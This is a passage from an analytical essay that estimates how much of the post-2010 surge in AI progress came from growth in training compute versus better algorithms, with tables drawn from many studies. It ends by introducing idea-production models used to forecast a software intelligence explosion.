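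If training compute doubles every six months, its estimated share of AI progress ranges from 43% to 70% because of uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. Using the 9.5-fold annual growth in compute for notable language models from 2017 to 2024 instead raises the estimate from 58% to 69%.

The Shapley shares are higher still, with 60 to 95% of the improvement due to compute:

| From | To | Compute (parameters and data) | Algorithms |
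|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |

An LSTM is a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all the tokens in parallel and is now the standard design. GPT-2 came only a year after the transformer model in the last row, so algorithms had little time to improve, while compute jumped. A share like this describes progress between two particular models rather than over the whole period.

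Ho and colleagues also checked whether algorithmic progress had sped up, by letting its rate change at various cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. The rates before and after the cutoff differed markedly only for 2017, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up. Their data were too sparse to rule out a moderate speed-up.

The paper presents the 22,000-fold figure with caution. No pair of models in its data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and the estimate combines gains from better algorithms with gains from better training text.

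### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five areas, mostly outside machine learning:

| Area | Data points | Effect of ten times more computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
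| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast | error about 0.3 °F smaller | 73 to 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In each area, performance rose by roughly equal steps each time computing power grew tenfold. Steady progress therefore took exponential growth in computing power.

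The last column measures how closely the points follow a line, not the share of progress due to compute. Go's 49% mostly means that programs with similar computing power differed a lot in strength. It doesn't mean that algorithms supplied the other half of the improvement. Apart from oil, where Thompson and colleagues first removed the time trend, the regressions have no term for the year, so any improvement in software that came along with faster computers counts as an effect of the computers.

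The chess figures show how large this effect could be. Computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year, or 90%. But the engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue expected only 200 points per tenfold increase when they planned its hardware, which would lower the share to 74%. Software clearly helped, as one study found that a recent program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level.

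Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship between computing power and performance is causal because engineers have tested it directly. The US weather agency, for example, checks whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before paying for a faster computer. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but weaker evidence of how much of the historical improvement it caused.

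### When compute and time rise together

Adding a term for the year doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that compute had grown at exactly the same rate g every year, so that ln(compute) = k + g × year. Substituting this into the simple curve gives

ln(error) = (a − b × k) − (b × g + c) × year

The data then determine the sum b × g + c, but not b × g and c separately. Attributing all progress to compute would fit the data as well as attributing it all to algorithms. Researchers can separate the two effects in real data only because some models used much more or much less compute than was usual for their time.

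The way laboratories choose how much compute to use may bias estimates of algorithmic progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories make this choice after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. If a laboratory with an unusually good algorithm also trains an unusually large model, the estimate attributes some of the algorithm's effect to compute and understates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory that is already ahead might train a smaller model to save money, which would make the estimate too high.

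Whitfill ran simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' fit overstates algorithmic progress and so understates compute's share. The exponent β, which measures how much more data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in their fit. Because β is in the denominator of the rate of algorithmic progress, the estimated rate could be nine times too high. Efficiency would then double about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and compute's share would be 93%. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways. Anson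 Ho, a lead author of the original study, nevertheless treated it as a possibly devastating objection in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence.

### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid this selection problem because researchers choose both the algorithm and the amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

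Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding word positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a better optimizer by 1.67, and a change in how the network rescales its numbers by 1.87. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, gives 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured a total of 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for three changes they didn't test (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only part of their weights for each token) raises the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain is 290 times larger than that.

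Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that it fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for transformers. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067). The transformer's advantage therefore grows as

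C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

so it rises about 2.4-fold each time compute rises tenfold. Within the experiments it went from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Most later improvements to the transformer had almost no effect on the exponent.

The other gain that depends on scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that data should grow about as fast as model size. The gain from using the 2022 approach instead of the 2020 one is small for small models but increases with scale.

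Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012 for a training run of 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better balance of model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in log terms. For a run of 1e16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold.

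This is a problem for growth accounting, because it makes the split depend on the order in which we add the factors. Take compute that grows 4.1-fold a year for 11 years, or 6.7 orders of magnitude, and use the gains at the two scales:

| Order | Due to compute | Due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then algorithms | 6.7 orders of magnitude (66%) | 3.5 (34%) |
| Algorithms first, then compute | 9.0 orders of magnitude (87%) | 1.3 (13%) |
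| Shapley average | 7.9 orders of magnitude (76%) | 2.4 (24%) |

About 2.2 orders of magnitude of progress can be credited to either algorithms or compute, depending on the method. These gains required both the invention of the transformer and the growth of compute, so no amount of data could justify assigning them to one cause alone. The usual method counts them as algorithmic progress because they appear as efficiency that rises over time. The Shapley average splits them evenly between the two causes, which is a reasonable convention.

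The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers of the same design, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when compared with slightly older transformers.

The main weakness of the 3,360-fold estimate is that it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would fall to 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total would rise to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held to the measured results at 1e16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers, so the LSTM exponent may understate how well LSTMs scale.

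The comparison with Ho and colleagues is also less close than it looks, because the two figures cover different periods. The 22,000-fold gain covers the nine years from 2014, while the total from Gundlach and colleagues covers the eleven years from 2012. Gundlach and colleagues report that their total falls short by a factor of 6.5. Over eleven years, a doubling every eight months would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, and the shortfall would be a factor of 28. The experiments could therefore account for a large part of the measured gain, but not all of it.

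Replies to the paper have mostly accepted that scale matters but disagreed about how much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used figures from an earlier version of the paper, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP. The same article argues that the paper may understate the effect of scale, because two other studies found that networks using only part of their weights for each token also gain more at larger scales.

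Epoch AI was more doubtful in its review, because the result rests on one set of very small experiments. It also noted that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain that improvement, but better training data might.

### Better data and uncounted compute

In the literature, "algorithmic progress" includes better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of it. Older models such as Llama 2 were trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Newer ones such as Qwen3 were also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer than web pages to what the benchmarks test.

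Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on many combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was equivalent to using 12.0 times more compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times more.

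Together, the two gains come to a measured 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, but independent savings of compute would multiply to about 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the network. Estimates that add up the gains from separate innovations are therefore probably too high.

The data gains may also shrink at larger scales. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can learn from almost any text, and strict filtering leaves too little for them. But the training recipes may matter more at larger scales, because many of their changes keep big training runs from failing. Those changes make additional compute usable, which is hard to express as compute saved.

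Some of the better data took a lot of compute to make. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, and needed only 3% of BERT's training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT. It also leaves out the compute used to train large models that write training text for new ones. Estimates of recent algorithmic progress therefore probably include some gains that came from compute.

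### Which estimates hold up

To compare the estimates, we can convert each of them to a share, assuming that compute grows fourfold a year:

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 73% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image recognition since 2012 | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) | 60% (40 to 81) |
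| Ho and colleagues | language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 58% (43 to 70) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 65% |
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 75% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | recent models on many benchmarks | 6 times (2 to 50) | 44% (26 to 67) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | all training, including after pretraining | 10 times (2 to 50) | 38% (26 to 67) |

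The first and fifth rows are the most reliable, because the researchers trained the models themselves under similar conditions. The two estimates are close, at 1.6 or 1.7 times a year, although one is for images and the other for text. But both come from small training runs and leave out gains that appear only at larger scales.

Compute probably supplied more than half of the growth in effective compute for training language models up to 2023. Allowing for scale raises compute's share, and Whitfill's correction, if it is right, raises it much further. The more precise figure of two-thirds is plausible but not reliable as a measurement, because 50% and 90% are also plausible and part of the progress came from compute and algorithms jointly.

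The last two rows are higher partly because they include reasoning models and other gains from training after the main run, for which developers publish few compute figures. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few suitable models to test whether the gains it reports depend on scale. Compute's share may therefore have fallen below half since 2023, but the evidence is weak.

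Other work from 2026 mostly uses rates in the middle of the table. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, this implies that compute's share is 60%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the training estimates with falls in the price of running a model of fixed capability. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it finds that the price falls give about the same rate as the training estimates, roughly 2.7-fold a year.

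Neither comparison removes the dependence on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which treats algorithms and compute as interchangeable in its own model, says the most helpful data would be estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. To get these estimates for the years since 2012, researchers would have to train old and new designs side by side with far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used. They would also need to know the pace of algorithmic progress before 2012 to work out how much of the acceleration compute explains.

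## How much of the surge the faster compute growth explains, and how the start date changes the answer

To find out how much of the acceleration came from compute, we have to compare growth rates after the break with growth rates before it. Let c be the number of times training compute doubles in a year and a the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles. A subscript 0 stands for the years before the break and a subscript 1 for the years after it. Effective compute then doubles c + a times a year. This gives two different shares:

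compute's share of progress = c₁ / (c₁ + a₁)

compute's share of the surge = (c₁ − c₀) / ((c₁ − c₀) + (a₁ − a₀))

Doubling times of 20 and 5.7 months mean that c₀ = 0.6 and c₁ = 2.1. For algorithms after the break, the studies of language models suggest a doubling about every 8 months (a₁ = 1.5), and the experiments with image networks suggest one every 16 months (a₁ = 0.75). The value before the break is much harder to find, so we assume for now that it was 0.5, a doubling every two years.

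With a₁ = 1.5, compute supplied 2.1 of the 3.6 doublings a year, or 58% of progress. The surge added 1.5 doublings a year from compute and 1.0 from algorithms, so compute accounts for 60% of it. With a₁ = 0.75, compute accounts for 74% of progress and 86% of the surge. These figures are illustrations, because a₀ is an assumption.

Compute's share of the surge would equal its share of progress if the ratio of algorithmic improvement to compute growth were the same before and after the break. If that ratio was higher before the break, compute's share of the surge is the larger of the two.

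A wrong guess about a₀ changes the answer only modestly. Even if algorithms had not improved at all before the break, faster compute growth would explain half of the surge with a₁ = 1.5 and two-thirds with a₁ = 0.75. The early growth of compute matters even less. Its doubling time could be anywhere from 16 to 31 months, but across that range the 60% estimate varies only from 58% to 63%. The largest uncertainty is in a₁. Across the interval that Ho and colleagues give for language models, compute's share of the surge ranges from 41% to 82%.

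### How fast algorithms improved before 2012

Most of the evidence on early algorithmic progress comes from outside machine learning. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected results on logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. If hardware performance doubled every two years, that puts a₀ between 0.25 and 0.5 doublings per year.

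The rate of improvement varies a lot between fields. In Boolean satisfiability, a program decides whether any choice of true and false values meets a long list of logical conditions. In competitions run on fixed hardware, the best programs needed about 10% less time each year, or 0.15 doublings in speed a year. Progress was much faster in mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Hernandez and Brown extended Grace's data to show that commercial programs for it doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, or 0.92 doublings a year. They know of no related field with faster measured progress over the period, but the head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark.

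Chess shows how rough estimates of the split between hardware and algorithms can be. The best programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Hardware's share of that gain depends on how many points a doubling of processor speed adds, and Grace's sources disagree on this. An old rule of thumb implies 77 points, while a change of hardware on a Swedish ratings list in 2008 suggests at most 30. If processor speed doubled every two years, hardware would have supplied between almost none and 39 of the 50 points. Grace's conclusion that hardware accounts for about half lies within this range, but the data do little to narrow it. The chess figures of Thompson and colleagues, in which hardware accounts for 74 to 90% of progress, would put a₀ for chess at only 0.06 to 0.18.

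Later comparisons of old and new software give similar results. Ho and colleagues describe one study in which software for linear programming became 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020 and software for mixed-integer problems became 50 times faster, while hardware became 20 times faster. In another, researchers ran satisfiability programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and early programs on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

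In a 2010 report quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a study of progress in algorithms, science advisers to the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. Claims like this may rest on fields where progress was unusually fast. Grace warns that people tend to report on such fields, and that easily measured qualities probably improve faster than others, so one should treat many of the estimates as optimistic. The competition results suffer least from this problem because the organizers planned the tests in advance, and those results show one of the lowest rates of progress. An a₀ below 0.5 therefore seems more likely than one above it.

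| Early algorithmic progress | a₀ | Share of surge if a₁ = 1.5 | Share of surge if a₁ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| Satisfiability competitions | 0.15 | 53% | 71% |
| Half as fast as hardware | 0.25 | 55% | 75% |
| As fast as hardware | 0.5 | 60% | 86% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.92 | 72% | 113% |

A share above 100% means that algorithmic progress slowed down after the break and faster compute growth more than made up for it.

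For machine learning itself, Grace found no rate of progress that can be converted into compute, because researchers had usually recorded accuracy without holding compute constant. For example, programs that analyze the grammar of sentences reached 90% accuracy in 1992 and 93% in 2008. The gain is small, but it isn't clear how much compute it would have required with the methods of 1992. Grace also notes that a field can slow down by one measure while it speeds up by another. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adds in a note on the findings that observers saw faster progress in machine learning by 2017. This is weak evidence that a₁ was higher than a₀.

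Someone could measure a₀ directly by retraining methods from, say, 1990, 2000 and 2009 and recording how much compute each needs to reach the same accuracy. Ho and colleagues mention a related experiment, in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a handwriting-recognition network from 1989 and cut its error rate by 60% using modern training techniques, without making the network larger. The computing would take little time, since the largest neural network in Epoch AI's list for 2008 and 2009 took 4.2e15 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could do in about 13 seconds at 32% utilisation. Reconstructing the old methods and finding good settings for them would be harder. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the decades before 2010.

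### The start date and above-trend compute

Moving the start of the fast period from 2010 to 2012 hardly changes its doubling time, but it strongly changes above-trend compute. This is actual training compute divided by what it would have been at the old growth rate. If the doubling times before and after the break are T₀ and T₁ months, then N years after the break

above-trend compute = 2^(N × (12/T₁ − 12/T₀))

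If compute doubled every 20 months before the break and every 5.7 months after it, the ratio of actual compute to the earlier trend grows 2.8-fold a year. The table shows this ratio in 2022 for several break dates, including 2009, where the fitted lines cross, and 2006, the early end of the range for that crossing point.

| Break | Years to 2022 | Doublings above trend | Above-trend compute |
|---|---|---|---|
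| 2006 | 16 | 24.1 | 18 million times |
| 2009 | 13 | 19.6 | 780,000 times |
| 2010 | 12 | 18.1 | 270,000 times |
| 2012 | 10 | 15.1 | 34,000 times |

Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 cuts above-trend compute by a factor of eight, so any single figure for it should include the break date.

Performance tends to rise in roughly equal steps as compute multiplies, so the number of doublings is the better guide to progress. The shorter period reduces that number by only a sixth, from 18.1 to 15.1. Compute's share of the surge doesn't change, because the extra doublings from compute and from algorithms fall in the same proportion.

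The formula also assumes that the two trend lines meet at the break, but Sevilla and colleagues' lines don't. Extending the early line to 2022 and comparing it with the end of the later line, at 6e22 FLOP, avoids this assumption. Above-trend compute is then a factor of roughly 3 million if the data are split at 2010 and 300,000 if they are split at 2012. Both figures are eight to ten times those from the formula because they include the gap between the lines at the break.

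The direct method still gives two very different answers because of the seven models from 2010 and 2011. Including them in the early period raises the end of its trend line from 2e14 to 3e15 FLOP, a fifteenfold rise in two years, when the slow trend would have produced little more than a doubling. Splitting the data at 2012 therefore treats some of the first growth of deep learning as part of the old trend, which makes the later growth look less exceptional. For this purpose, a split at 2010 is safer than one at the better-known date of 2012.

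### The switch to deep networks

So far, algorithms have improved at a steady rate in these calculations. But the turn to deep learning also replaced one family of methods with another, and it happened only once. Suppose that this switch was worth J doublings of compute. Over a period of N years that includes it,

compute's share of progress = c₁N / (c₁N + a₁N + J)

If J = 5, the new methods did as well as the old ones with 32 times less compute. Over ten years with a₁ = 1.5, compute supplies 21 doublings, steady algorithmic progress 15 and the switch 5. The switch lowers compute's share of progress from 58% to 51%. Over five years the share falls to 46%, because the switch is just as large but compute has had less time to grow. Compute's share of the surge also falls, from 60% to 50% over ten years and to 43% over five.

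Five doublings is only an assumption. The best comparison is probably the later switch from recurrent networks to transformers. Ho and colleagues estimate that this switch was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46 times, or 1.7 to 5.5 doublings. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77 times over LSTMs at 2017 compute levels, or 6.3 doublings.

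The switch to deep networks may have been larger than either. Yann LeCun, who developed the kind of network that AlexNet used, wrote in a 2013 email reproduced by Grace that AlexNet's team got 15% error when everyone else got 25%. Converting that gain into doublings of compute would require knowing how much compute the older methods needed to reach 15%, and perhaps no amount would have been enough.

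#### Before AlexNet, at AlexNet or in 2014

The right place to start for explaining the surge is just before AlexNet, because the period then includes the switch, which helped speed up progress. The same start date also suits the broader question of why AI was so much better in 2022 than a decade earlier.

Measuring progress from AlexNet onward leaves out what the field gained by switching to deep learning. Hernandez and Brown started there when they measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. Their result helps to answer how much of the progress within deep learning came from scaling it up.

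Another problem with starting from AlexNet is that it was a large model for its time. It used about six times the compute that Sevilla and colleagues' trend line gives for September 2012, so comparing it with a typical model from 2022 misses 2.6 doublings of growth in typical compute. In the ten-year example without the switch, this would lower compute's share of progress from 58% to 55%. Starting from the trend line is better than starting from a famous model because it avoids this error.

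Ho and colleagues start their main extrapolation in 2014, the date of the earliest model in their data with known training compute. By then the switch to deep networks was well under way, so a 2014 start is suitable for studying how an established deep learning field progresses. It reveals little about the surge because it leaves out the earlier slow period needed for comparison. For language models, the period also includes a one-off change, the arrival of the transformer in 2017, which Ho and colleagues estimate was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

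Their data also show the effect of the start date in practice. In this table of their Shapley shares, the end point is either GPT-3 or Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021:

| Starting model | Compute's share, ending with GPT-3 | Compute's share, ending with Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | 81% | 78% |
| LSTM, 2016 | 89% | 86% |
| Transformer, 2018 | 93% | 87% |

The later the start, the fewer changes of method the period includes and the higher compute's share. These are shares of the fall in prediction error, so they aren't comparable with the 51% and 58% above. Ho and colleagues think compute's share rose mainly for another reason, which is that spending on compute outpaced algorithmic progress in the later years. CSET's 2022 report *AI and Compute*, which has the same title as OpenAI's article, similarly observed that new leading models more often came from larger networks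 and more powerful computers than from new concepts.

### Compute and methods as causes of each other

We can't use this breakdown of the growth to work out what would have happened if compute had kept growing at its old pace. That would require compute and algorithms to be independent, but they were linked in at least three ways.

One explanation for the surge in compute is that the success of deep learning attracted the money to buy it. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Spending on individual projects rose as well. At Google's public rental prices, AlphaGo Zero's training run would have cost about $35 million, though Google's own costs were probably much lower. If nobody would have paid for such runs without the success of deep learning, then the new methods also caused the surge in compute,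 and in that sense they explain the whole acceleration.

This account explains the years after AlexNet better than it explains the break itself. The best estimate from the 2022 data puts the break around 2009, three years before AlexNet won its contest. Researchers were already moving to graphics chips by then, which made more compute available without large budgets. But the date is uncertain by about three years either way, so we can't rule out that success came first.

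The new methods also made extra compute more useful. Google's 2007 n-gram models apparently used at least as much compute as AlexNet, but they used it to count word sequences. Compute on that scale was evidently not enough to start the deep learning boom. But LeCun said in the same email that AlexNet's method was his own old convolutional network with a few tricks, and he credited its success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". The method was more than two decades old, but showing what it could do required fast chips and a large set of labeled images. In 2018, OpenAI likewise described compute as often complementary to algorithmic advances.

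Finally, compute helps researchers find better algorithms. According to LeCun, AlexNet's team could train a network in about a week on a single machine, and they spent eight months trying ways to improve it. Their trial runs don't count as training compute, so the improvements they found that way show up as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without much compute could easily discard it.

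#### When the contributions add up to more than 100%

A rough calculation shows how much this dependence can matter. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew in proportion to compute^0.39, so each doubling of compute added 0.39 doublings to measured algorithmic efficiency. If this held throughout the period after the break, with a₁ = 1.5 and a₀ = 0.5, the surge would still be 2.5 doublings a year.

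If compute had kept growing at its old rate, it would have doubled 1.5 fewer times a year, and measured algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about 0.6 fewer times (0.39 × 1.5). Together, that would have removed 2.1 of the surge's 2.5 doublings, so faster compute growth was necessary for 83% of the surge. If instead compute had grown as it did but algorithms had kept improving at their old rate, 1.0 of the 2.5 doublings, or 40%, would have disappeared.

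The two figures add up to 123% because some of the progress needed both causes. The earlier growth accounting credited all of this joint progress to algorithms, which left 60% for compute. Both 60% and 83% can be correct because they are answers to different questions. The 83% figure is closer to what most people mean when they ask how much of the surge faster compute growth explains, but it relies on extrapolating from small experiments with language models to the whole field.

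Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, rather than a steady stream of discoveries, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. But in their results, most of that progress also required the invention of the transformer.

### Carey's and Garfinkel's warnings

If compute explains much of the surge, the surge may be hard to sustain. Two writers argued this soon after OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time in 2018.

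In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long spending could keep up with the growth in compute. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. Companies would reach that limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of national output, and would reach its limit in five to six years. Specialized chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey's overall estimate was that the trend could last between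 3.5 and 10 years.

Carey also calculated what the trend would make possible before it ended. A typical estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Running such a simulation for 18 years, the length of a childhood, would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6e26 FLOP. On the 2018 trend, the largest experiment would pass that level within 3.5 years. That much compute might be enough to match an adult's abilities if the learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's and had similar data and built-in knowledge.

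Carey's main point, that growth at this pace could not last, proved correct over the next few years, but the rapid growth did not end because of cost. Growth in frontier compute slowed to four to five times a year while the largest runs still cost far less than $20 billion. If compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 1.6e31 FLOP, some 30,000 times as much as Grok 4.

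The slower growth pushed Carey's limits further into the future. GPT-4.5's training run cost about $390 million in early 2025. If costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, as recent estimates suggest they have, a single run would reach $20 billion in 2028 or 2029 and $200 billion between 2030 and 2032. Carey's brain milestone also arrived later than the 2018 trend implied, with Grok 4 coming within about 15% of it. This is a poor test of the underlying idea because Carey's sources for the brain's computing needs range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, and the idea also required a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's.

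In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel questioned whether fast compute growth was good news for AI progress. Observers already had a rough idea of how quickly AI was improving, so if they learned that compute had grown faster than they thought, they should conclude that each doubling had produced less progress than they had assumed. They should also expect the growth to end sooner, because faster growth is harder to afford. Garfinkel therefore thought it natural to expect that progress would slow fairly soon, and that AI would be less capable by then than enthusiasts hoped.

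Garfinkel noted that people in most other sciences see rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research without developing new drugs any faster. Anyone who sees rising inputs differently in AI ought to explain why.

Garfinkel considered one such reason, that AI might become much more capable once compute passes a threshold, such as the amount a brain uses. If so, faster growth would mean reaching the threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten, regardless of what each doubling had achieved so far. But this argument works only if the threshold is known from separate evidence, compute reaches it before growth stalls, and reaching it is nearly sufficient for the gain in capability. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing.

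The argument about returns is sound, but its strength depends on the growth rate. Suppose observers had expected compute to double every two years. A doubling time of 3.4 months means seven times as many doublings, so each doubling would have produced only a seventh as much progress as they had believed. With the later estimate of 5.7 months, each would have produced about a quarter as much. The correction is still large, but OpenAI's data exaggerated it because they covered a short and unusual period.

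Past returns to compute are also an unreliable guide to future ones, because new methods can change them. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, doubling the compute reduced the avoidable part of an LSTM's error by 4.5% and that of a transformer by 6.2%, which is more than a third larger. An estimate of the returns made in 2016 from recurrent networks such as LSTMs would therefore have been too low.

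Garfinkel was wrong to expect an early slowdown. Compute kept growing quickly after 2018, though more slowly than OpenAI had estimated, and in 2024 Epoch AI still called it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates a further acceleration in AI progress to April 2024. Growth in training compute did not speed up again then, so the acceleration is probably due more to other causes, such as reasoning models and better training data.

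With a₁ = 1.5, effective compute doubles 3.6 times a year. If training compute went back to doubling every 20 months and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would double 2.1 times a year. If algorithmic gains depend on scale as they did in the transformer experiments, the rate would instead fall to about 1.5, not far above the 1.1 doublings a year assumed for the decades before the break.

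## What the break does to estimates of the returns to AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, they could keep improving their own software even on a fixed stock of chips. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Forecasters call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. In their models, the returns parameter r determines whether the loop speeds up or dies out, and they estimate r from past research. Most of the data come from years when compute was growing much faster than before 2010, and the estimates of r differ greatly depending on whether compute counts as a research input.

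### The idea-production equation

The usual equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the algorithmic efficiency of the software.
- I is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
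- λ measures how much more progress comes from more input at the same time. It is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts.
- β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same input produces.

The returns parameter is r = λ/β. When efficiency grows steadily, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of I must equal β times the growth rate of A. This gives a quick way to estimate r:

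r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Here g_A and g_I are the growth rates of efficiency and input. Estimating λ and β separately is much harder because A and I usually rise together. In data for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

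Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each gain in efficiency then makes the next one come faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

Efficiency can still grow quickly for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example in which r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one month. Efficiency would then double five or six times in the first year. If r were 1.4 instead, each doubling would take 18% less time than the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after about five and a half months, though physical limits would stop it earlier.

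Strictly, the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently the software runs, while most estimates of r use the efficiency of training. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at similar rates. The compute needed to run image networks halved every 15 months, almost the same pace as for training.

### One rate of progress, two values of r

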